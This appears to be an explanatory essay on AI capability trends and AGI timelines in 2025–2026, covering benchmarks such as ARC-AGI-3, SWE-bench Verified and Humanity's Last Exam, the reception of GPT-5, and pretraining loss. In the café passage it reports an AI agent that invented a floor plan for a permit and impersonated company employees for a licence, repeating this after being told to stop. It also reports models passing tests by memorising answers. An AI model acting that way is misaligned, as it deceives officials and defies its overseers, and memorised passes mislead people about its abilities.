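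The best verified score was 0.51% at launch. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the best score with only 7.78%, though it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score incredible for both how good and how bad it was.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend partly on the settings and software used to run the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when it got too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The following month, NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a larger agent system around it.

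ARC Prize now reports scores for two setups. In the standard one, a model can keep only the notes it writes between moves. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves its hidden reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

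According to The Decoder, Chollet had argued at the launch that AGI shouldn't need special handholding if ordinary people can manage without it. This is a fair complaint about some of the added software. Zeng and colleagues, for example, had models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan, a strategy that people had worked out for them. The complaint is weaker for the adapter, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a model that can't do so faces a harder test. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter score seems the better comparison with people.

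These games also reversed the old pattern of cost, with the higher score costing less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the standard setup the model scored 38.6% for about $48,000 when told to reason moderately, and 62.7% for about $26,000 when told to reason as much as possible. The second run was cheaper because the model thought more about each move and needed fewer moves. With the adapter, the full test cost about $19,000. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Chollet had asked for this sort of efficiency, although action counts exclude the large amount of computation between actions.

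### Better tests or a moved target

Work on ARC-AGI-2 had begun in 2022, and work on the third version was already under way when Chollet announced o3's score. These dates largely count against the suspicion that he brought out a harder test each time AI passed the last one. He also made a testable prediction in that announcement. Early tests suggested that o3 might score less than 30% on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95%. The released o3 scored under 3%.

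His criterion for AGI is less consistent. In a clip from the June 2024 interview, summarised in TwinMind's *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, he accepted that a model scoring 80% on ARC could mean AGI, preferably without training aimed at the test. Six months later o3 scored 87.5%, and he wrote that passing ARC "does not equate to achieving AGI". His caveat about training does apply to o3, and he had stated it beforehand. But the public puzzles are so widely available online that hardly any later language model could have avoided the caveat either, which protects his view from almost any counterexample. New kinds of puzzle were a reasonable solution, since they gave models a fresh chance to pass.

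Chollet offered a better criterion in the December announcement. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. By this standard, releasing a new version of ARC-AGI is part of the test, and progress shows in how long each version lasts. The first lasted about five years, until o3. AI systems took about 20 months to reach 85% on the second version's hidden puzzles. The third lasted a little over five months if the adapter counts, and is still some way from saturation if it doesn't. This is evidence for shorter timelines by the sceptic's own criterion, though it doesn't count against the diffusion view.

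ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may not meet the criterion that ordinary people can do the tasks. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that call for new ideas, and most people don't find invention easy. If ordinary testers can't do the new tasks, the foundation will have changed what it measures, and AI's failures on them won't show the gap between people and AI that the first three versions showed.

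### Chollet's forecast

In 2025 Chollet told podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. That implies roughly 2030, which was also Kokotajlo's median in late 2025, although the two men define AGI differently.

His view of what AI still lacked changed less. He now granted that reasoning models had some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize (2025) ranked the invention of reasoning models with that of language models. But in January 2026 he and his co-authors thought reasoning models were reliable only where their training covered the subject and something could check the answers. ARC puzzles meet the second condition because a solver can test a rule on the examples. He and his co-authors also expected existing AI to take another five to ten years to spread, even within business, and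 wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained science fiction.

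## Hard benchmarks that models came to master

Most of the hard benchmarks that AI companies quoted in 2025 and 2026 cover subjects that models train on and use questions with checkable answers. Chollet thought reasoning models were reliable under these conditions. Three of the best known of these benchmarks, GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam, require a lot of expert knowledge, unlike the ARC-AGI puzzles.

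GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how GPQA's makers checked that people couldn't just look up the answers. Skilled people from other fields spent an average of over half an hour on each question, with free use of the web, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were working towards doctorates in the right field got 65%. AI companies usually quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that experts tended to get right and non-experts tended to get wrong.

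SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a program then runs tests that the model never sees. The model has to pass all of them, both those that failed before the original fix and those that check that nothing else has broken.

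Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in January 2025, has 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand experts. Its tasks include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and saying how many paired tendons a particular small hummingbird bone supports (University of Sydney, 2026).

| | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | Humanity's Last Exam |
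|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Pick one of four answers to a graduate-level science question | Fix a reported bug in a real project | Give a short, exact answer to a specialist's question |
| Score at launch | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 8.0% (o1, January 2025) |
| Human baseline | 81% for experts | None, though people wrote the original fixes | None for the whole exam |
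| Score in 2026 | 95.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, top as of 1 September) | 95% (Claude Fable 5, June) | 59.0%, or 64.5% with tools (Claude Mythos 5, June) |

The 2026 scores come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, TokenFeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on* and R&D World (2026). TokenFeed is the weakest of these sources, so the SWE-bench Verified score needs the most caution.

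The human baselines are also unreliable. LabIndex gives experts 81% on GPQA Diamond, but this probably overstates their ability, because the benchmark's makers chose the questions partly because experts had answered them correctly. Humanity's Last Exam has no obvious human score, because no single person knows all its subjects, which include hummingbird bones and Palmyrene. *ReThinker* (2026) puts experts above 90% on it, which is hard to reconcile with a check by the exam's own makers in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

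### How a score can rise without much new ability

The obvious explanation for a rise from 39% to 95% is that models got better at science, but scores can also rise because test questions leaked into the training data (contamination) or because a company trained its model on many tasks in the same format. Errors in the answer key also distort scores, lowering them for a model that answers correctly and raising them for one that has memorised the official answers.

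Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, ten of which have wrong official answers. A model that can solve 60% of the 90 sound questions scores 54. Then 20 questions, 18 sound and two with wrong answers, leak along with their official answers. The next model is no better at the subject but remembers all 20 answers. It gets those questions and 60% of the 72 sound ones that didn't leak, so it scores about 63, nine points higher than the first model.

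The wrong answers in the answer key also help auditors catch this. A perfect solver who had never seen the key would score 90, apart from lucky guesses, so a score well above 90 suggests that the model knows the key.

Training aimed at a benchmark's format is harder to detect than leaked questions, and it may matter more. It isn't cheating, and the model gains a real skill, though perhaps a narrower one than the benchmark's name implies. Benchmarks need answers that a program can mark, because testing is otherwise slow and expensive, and training with verifiable rewards needs such answers too. So the tasks that make convenient benchmarks are also the easiest for companies to train on, and scores will tend to overstate progress on other work even if no questions leak.

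### What auditors found

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, most often hidden tests that required details missing from the bug report. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs although the task describes only one.

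OpenAI also used GPT-5 to check whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized any of the test. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought included details from the project's release notes about a parameter that the hidden tests required.

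The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the fixes should get stuck at around 84%. In the six months before the audit, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Models may have been running out of fair problems, but someone with long timelines could have taken the small gain as a sign that progress was slowing.

The 95% reported for Claude Fable 5 four months later is odd for the opposite reason. To score that high, the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed problems. Some were perhaps guessable, since a good programmer might happen to choose the name the tests expect. For many of the others, it seems more likely that the model had memorized the published fixes. If so, the last ten points or so are a poor measure of skill at fixing bugs.

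OpenAI had advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the advice. Some of the broken tasks favoured the models, because their tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

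On Humanity's Last Exam, errors mostly made models look worse. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models of the day had got it wrong. A question with a wrong official answer could pass this test because even correct responses would be marked wrong. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article also reports that an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, found about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading. Phan and colleagues put the figure at 18% for biology, chemistry and health.

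In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a score, so these figures don't mean that most of the official answers were wrong. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on questions where the wording or the answer changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole exam. Together, those rises imply that about a quarter of the questions had an error that could affect the result.

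The corrections also made GPT-5.2 look less overconfident. Its calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy, fell from 45 to 36, apparently because some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were right. These gains may be slightly overstated. The team used AI models to help find suspicious answers, so the new key may favor answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

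The top score on GPQA Diamond, equivalent to 189 of 198 questions, leaves almost no room to measure further progress. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or 16, may be invalid. If so, the top-scoring model matched the official answer on at least seven of those, compared with about four expected from blind guessing.

### Two readings of saturation

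For people with short timelines, the breadth of the gains matters as much as their size. The same general models improved on all of these tests, including those in chemistry and debugging. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score without tools rose from 8% to 59% in 17 months.

Leaks can't explain everything, either. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the underlying model had designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The two open problems had no known answers for the model to memorise. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means superb at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others.

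A common version of this argument, that models mastered in months tests built to last for years, is fair for GPQA and SWE-bench Verified but less so for Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues wrote at the exam's launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best model that Zhai and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, scored 40% on the original questions and 48% on the corrected ones. Models without tools therefore seem to have been slightly behind the schedule that Phan and colleagues thought plausible.

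People with long timelines reply that these tests don't measure work. Scientists rarely get a well-posed question with four possible answers, and much of their job is working out which question to ask. If GPQA measured what scientists do, models that beat the experts should already have replaced many scientists, and they haven't. Phan and colleagues partly agree, cautioning that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself show that AI could do research on its own or that it was AGI.

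The lack of automation is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for someone who holds the diffusion view. If employers take decades to adopt even excellent AI, few jobs would have changed by 2026 whether or not the benchmarks measured work. An architecture sceptic who expects useful AI to spread quickly can use the argument more consistently, but has to explain why regulation, habit and cost aren't the reason adoption is slow.

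Both camps had forecast that most benchmarks would saturate, so saturation alone should barely shift anyone from one to the other, but it does help rule out some explanations. People given a search engine and half an hour got most of GPQA's questions wrong, so if leaks account for only a small part of a 95% score, the models are doing more than looking things up. A lack of chemistry knowledge probably isn't what still prevents AI from doing a chemist's job, and the camps' remaining disagreement is about everything else the job involves.

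### Tests that look more like a job

Several groups have tried to measure the rest of the job directly. The podcast host Rob Wiblin compared their results in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July. He distinguishes clean tasks, which have clear instructions and quick feedback, from messy ones. For example, someone running a company has to decide what deserves attention, and may wait months to see the effects of a decision without ever learning whether it was right.

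GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, consists of computer-based tasks that experienced professionals designed for 44 occupations. Graders compare the AI's work with a professional's. The best models won about 40% of the comparisons at first. By July 2026, a human answer had less than a 5% chance of beating one from Claude Fable 5. AI graders had replaced the original human ones by then, and people might be less generous. But the improvement is probably real, because the AI graders had preferred the human work less than a year earlier. The bigger limitation is that GDPval tests only work that someone has already turned into well-specified tasks.

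In Vending-Bench 2, an AI runs a simulated business with one vending machine and $500 to start. It has to deal with suppliers, choose stock and set prices. Over the year to July 2026, the typical final balance of the leading models rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

Even here, the score reflects several different things. Some newer models earned less because their training had made them more ethical, and the game rewards ruthlessness. The best strategy is also odd, since it involves persuading suppliers to sell their goods for almost nothing. The models' main weakness was that they didn't stop to work out how to win, which Wiblin thinks any sensible person would do.

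AA-Briefcase tests models on a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and people who want different things. Fable 5 did best, but completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. It is hard to judge how poor this result is without knowing how many requirements each task has. If a task had 30 independent requirements and a model met each one 90% of the time, it would meet all of them in about 4% of tasks. Such a model might be quite useful to a manager who checked its work, but nowhere near ready to replace the person who does the job now.

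### A café and a shop

In the two most realistic of these experiments, the company Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of real businesses, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco.

The café's agent, Mona, found an electricity supplier, dealt with Swedish bureaucracy and manages two baristas over Slack. It usually orders the day's food and coffee in time. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no way to cook them, and invented a floor plan for its application for outdoor seating. It tried to get an alcohol licence by posing as an Andon Labs employee, and after the company told it to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name. After two months the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had dropped from $18,000 to $2,000.

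Luna, which runs the San Francisco shop using Claude, handles daily operations reasonably well but does almost no long-term strategic planning. Over about three months, the shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.

Wiblin calls the café a partial success, since it does open and serve coffee, and most new human-run cafés also close within a few years. Two businesses over a few months can't show much about whether AI managers are worse than human ones. For a proper comparison, Andon Labs would need human managers with the same premises and starting money. The mistakes are informative even without one, because no ordinary manager would keep impersonating colleagues to get a licence after being caught, and a café owner can't hand over the business to a system that might.

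### Is the gap between clean and messy tasks shrinking?

AI is improving at both exam-style and messy tasks. On the messy ones, Wiblin says models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". No available test shows which kind is improving faster, because the results have no common unit. For example, a tenfold rise in money on a vending-machine test can't be converted into points on a science exam.

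Saturation makes the comparison even harder. Once scores on clean tests are near 100%, any progress on messy tests will seem to narrow the gap, even if models are still improving faster at clean tasks that are harder than those in the existing tests.

Timelines depend heavily on how far training on checkable tasks carries over to everything else. If a lot carries over, companies may get models that are competent managers just by continuing to train them on code and mathematics, but if little does, they could end up with superhuman programmers that still can't run a café. Wiblin thinks the AI companies may know more about this from unpublished experiments.

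His own timeline got about a year shorter over the first half of 2026. The poor results on messy tasks were the only evidence on his list that pushed it the other way. He would change his mind substantially if the Andon Labs businesses began to make a profit and compete with human-run ones, which he would take as a sign that AI was getting close to doing entire jobs.

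## The reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Many people judge AI progress by whether the newest model impresses them. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (February) and GPT-5 (August) disappointed enough of them to revive the claim that AI had hit a wall.

### What a wall would be

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Researchers call its average error the loss, or log-perplexity. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of about 0.92, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of about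 0.69.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss before anyone trains the model. A standard one is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Raising N and D takes more computing power, so the formula also says roughly what extra computing power buys.

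Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers a model's loss by less than the one before. Suppose the removable part of the loss is 1.0 and each increase cuts it by 30%. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.30, the second by 0.21 and the third by about 0.15, although the third takes a hundred times as much additional computing power as the first. The scaling laws predict diminishing returns of this kind, so such returns can't be evidence that scaling has broken down.

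A lower loss does not necessarily make a model more useful. Researchers have generally considered predictions of benchmark scores from a training budget unreliable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) dispute this in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that a simple formula described how accuracy on several popular tests rose with the budget, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Their finding leaves open whether those tests measure skills that employers would pay for.

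"Wall" can mean several things. Pretraining would have hit a wall if a much larger run missed its predicted loss by a wide margin. Scaling would have stopped being useful if the loss kept falling while models got no better at anything people wanted. AI progress as a whole would have stalled only if scores on many kinds of task stopped rising for a good while, whatever the companies tried. One underwhelming product can't easily show any of this, especially when outsiders don't know how much computing power went into it.

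### Two releases and a number

GPT-4.5 was the closest thing to a public test of scaling. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wrote on the day of its release that each increase of 0.5 in the GPT version number had meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. He found the new model a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to pinpoint.

Results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, were similar. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI later dropped, at 137.6, eight points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and slightly above the trend for models without reasoning training. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.7. Making the model bigger had raised scores about as much as it used to, but training a model to reason had raised them more.

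Under Karpathy's rule, GPT-5 should have used a hundred times the pretraining computing power of GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in February that GPT-5 would instead be a system combining the GPT series with the reasoning models. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used less. If so, GPT-5 could hardly show that larger training runs had stopped working, because its own training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

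The name "GPT-5" still raised expectations. According to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-4 was the first model that many companies found useful enough to build into their products. People expected the next whole number to bring a similar change, and Altman encouraged that expectation by comparing GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert.

*Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the model on 7 August as the company's best yet for coding and agents, with a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The launch went badly. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning and had to restore them for paying users. GPT-5 also included a router that decided whether a question needed a quick answer or a long chain of thought, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it failed almost immediately. Some people's first impression of GPT-5 must therefore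 have come from a faulty router that sent hard questions to the weaker part of the system.

### Better than which model?

Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Much of the press agreed. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a launch-day article, described a shift from giant leaps to incremental gains as a defining feature of the industry.

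Epoch AI's scores can support this verdict or its opposite, depending on which earlier model the reader picks. GPT-5 scored 150.0.

| Earlier model | Released | Score | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | 3.1 |

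Journalists and AI enthusiasts, who had been using o3 for months, saw a gain of about three points. The margin of error on o3-pro's score is wide enough that its true level might have been at least as high as GPT-5's. GPT-5 looked just as ordinary beside rival companies' models. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found the model roughly level with Gemini and Grok on GPQA's science questions, no better than Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and ahead on FrontierMath by about as much as the trend implied.

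Someone who had only used GPT-4o might have gained 21 points overnight, if the router was working.

GPT-4 had no such close predecessors. A version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scores 113 on the same index, 13 points below GPT-4. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the step to GPT-5 would probably have looked bigger than the step to GPT-4. Epoch AI also found dramatic improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time.

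Points gained per year are the useful measure of whether progress is slowing. Since the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. That pace gives a little over two points in two months, which is close to GPT-5's lead over the two-month-old o3-pro. Epoch AI's trend line passes through 150.07 on the day of GPT-5's release, almost exactly GPT-5's score. The match is less impressive than it looks because Epoch AI drew the line afterwards, using record-setting models up to June 2026, including GPT-5. The scores are still good evidence against a slowdown, but that trend line did not exist in August 2025.

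Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5's release. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they asked how solid people's evidence could be if an update to one product changed their view of where AI was heading. They viewed GPT-5 itself fairly positively. Hardly anyone had been using reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones came out, and GPT-5's router greatly increased their use. They considered this successful product work, of the kind needed before abilities make much difference.

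Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the release of GPT-5 shouldn't have won them converts. It had more bearing on scepticism about current AI architectures, though not much. Even so, they took OpenAI's emphasis on usability as a sign that the companies were coming round to their view of how technology spreads, which gave that view modest support.

### How the index works

A simple average of benchmark scores would be useless for comparing models years apart, because old models never took the new tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and assumes that

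expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. Tests given to several generations of models link the old models to the new ones.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should score 50%. Models at 150, 160 and 170 should score about 73%, 88% and 95%. The gain from each ten-point increase in ability shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7 as the test saturates. The index is meant to correct for this, so that small gains near the top of an easy test don't look like a slowdown.

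The numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. There is no independent way to check that going from 150 to 160 is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140, and a straight line on this chart is partly a product of the formula.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted results not used to fit it. Three measures showed a clear acceleration: the index, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's measure of task length. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. By September 2026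 it estimated that the index was rising 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for those with it.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual programming problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained their models to work within these limits. It also had only a year of scores from before the reasoning models, which may be too few to reveal a change.

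The index's most important limit is that the three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. These subjects best suit training with verifiable rewards, a form of reinforcement learning done after pretraining. The index is good evidence that AI's abilities in these subjects did not stall, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI got better at tasks such as running a café.

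80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI, used the index to reject the claim that GPT-5 had been a massive failure. It took more seriously the concern that the gains from reasoning models would be hard to sustain. Much of the gain came from letting the models think for longer, and from a kind of training that uses enormous amounts of computing power for each improvement. Companies had started with almost no computing power devoted to either, and there weren't enough chips in the world for another thousandfold increase. Many forecasters lengthened their timelines in late 2025 partly for this reason. 80,000 Hours wasn't convinced, because each earlier method had also run into diminishing returns, and each time the companies had found something else to scale up.

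### Opus 4.5 and Mythos

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had almost the opposite reception to GPT-5. Willison (2026), a programmer, thought it and GPT-5.2 had crossed an "invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems suddenly became possible. Yet Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, the same as GPT-5 had scored three months earlier and four points below the trend.

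An excited reception therefore predicts the index no better than a disappointed one. The index may also have missed small gains in reliability, which can matter a great deal to someone who wants to leave an agent working alone. In 80,000 Hours' view, any such gains would have come from training on those tasks specifically, rather than from skill at mathematics carrying over.

Anyone who took GPT-5 to mean that AI progress had largely stopped was wrong. In the ten months after its release, the top score in Epoch AI's data rose by 12.5 points, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year and slightly faster than the trend. No model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, which might have renewed sceptics' doubts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

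It is harder to say whether progress has sped up a second time. Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the company's earlier models, and there are two main explanations. One is that Mythos was a much larger model, as suggested by its cost to use, which was about five times its predecessor's. A company can make a jump in size like that only occasionally. The other is that Anthropic's progress had sped up overall, perhaps because its own AI was helping with the research.

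On a chart, the first explanation would appear as a single jump and the second as a steeper line. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and thought both had happened. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the points quite well.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of how much of the apparent acceleration is tied to model size. Comparing only Opus models should hold size more nearly constant. Their scores rose about 14 points a year from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, and about 17 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, which belongs to the larger Mythos class, scores rose 23 points a year. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore appears only when the larger model is included, and the rest is small enough that it could be noise. The check is imperfect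 because Anthropic may have used Mythos to help train Opus 5.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, doubts that even a steeper slope would be new. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before reasoning training. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later.

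### OpenAI's pretraining record

Until November 2026, outsiders argued about a pretraining wall without seeing the losses. OpenAI's chief scientist then published the company's record of these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), as part of a proposal to limit how fast AI companies advance. The figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. The differences look small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

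The sceptics of 2025 were partly right, because OpenAI's main line of models had stopped getting better at predicting text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and the much later GPT-5.5 only about matched it.

But models kept improving in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the best models improve overall. A halt in pretraining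 would slow progress considerably but not end it.

The halt also ended. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but would take less than a year at the new one. Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown, since each further reduction takes more compute.

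Short-timeline readers found this alarming. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) called the acceleration remarkable. They also thought further training might be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case another pretraining wall would come too late to matter.

The most persuasive sceptical reply is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw thinks the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with more computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same way. This explanation does not depend on AI systems doing research, and it predicts that the burst of progress will end. It is also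 consistent with GPT-5.5 having only returned to the level of GPT-4.5. Later models went further, but some of that progress may have come earlier if OpenAI's pretraining had gone to plan.

Others doubt the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text from its own code. A model that had seen more code in training could do better on such a test without being much better at anything else. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company didn't correct for this, the graph understates the progress before 2026 and exaggerates the contrast with what followed. The change in tokens couldn't explain a steep fall among models that all split text the same way.

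Raschka takes the record as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, but would like to see the same graph plotted against compute instead of date, which would show whether OpenAI had found better methods or mostly used more computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's curve, which also shows loss falling over time. If gw is right, OpenAI's curve should flatten once the backlog runs out. Another drop of 0.15 in a year would be very hard to attribute to catching up.

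## The growing length of tasks that AI agents complete

METR's time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person needs for them. Pretraining loss and Epoch AI's index can also show that models are improving, but their units don't mean much outside AI research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in March 2025, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours.

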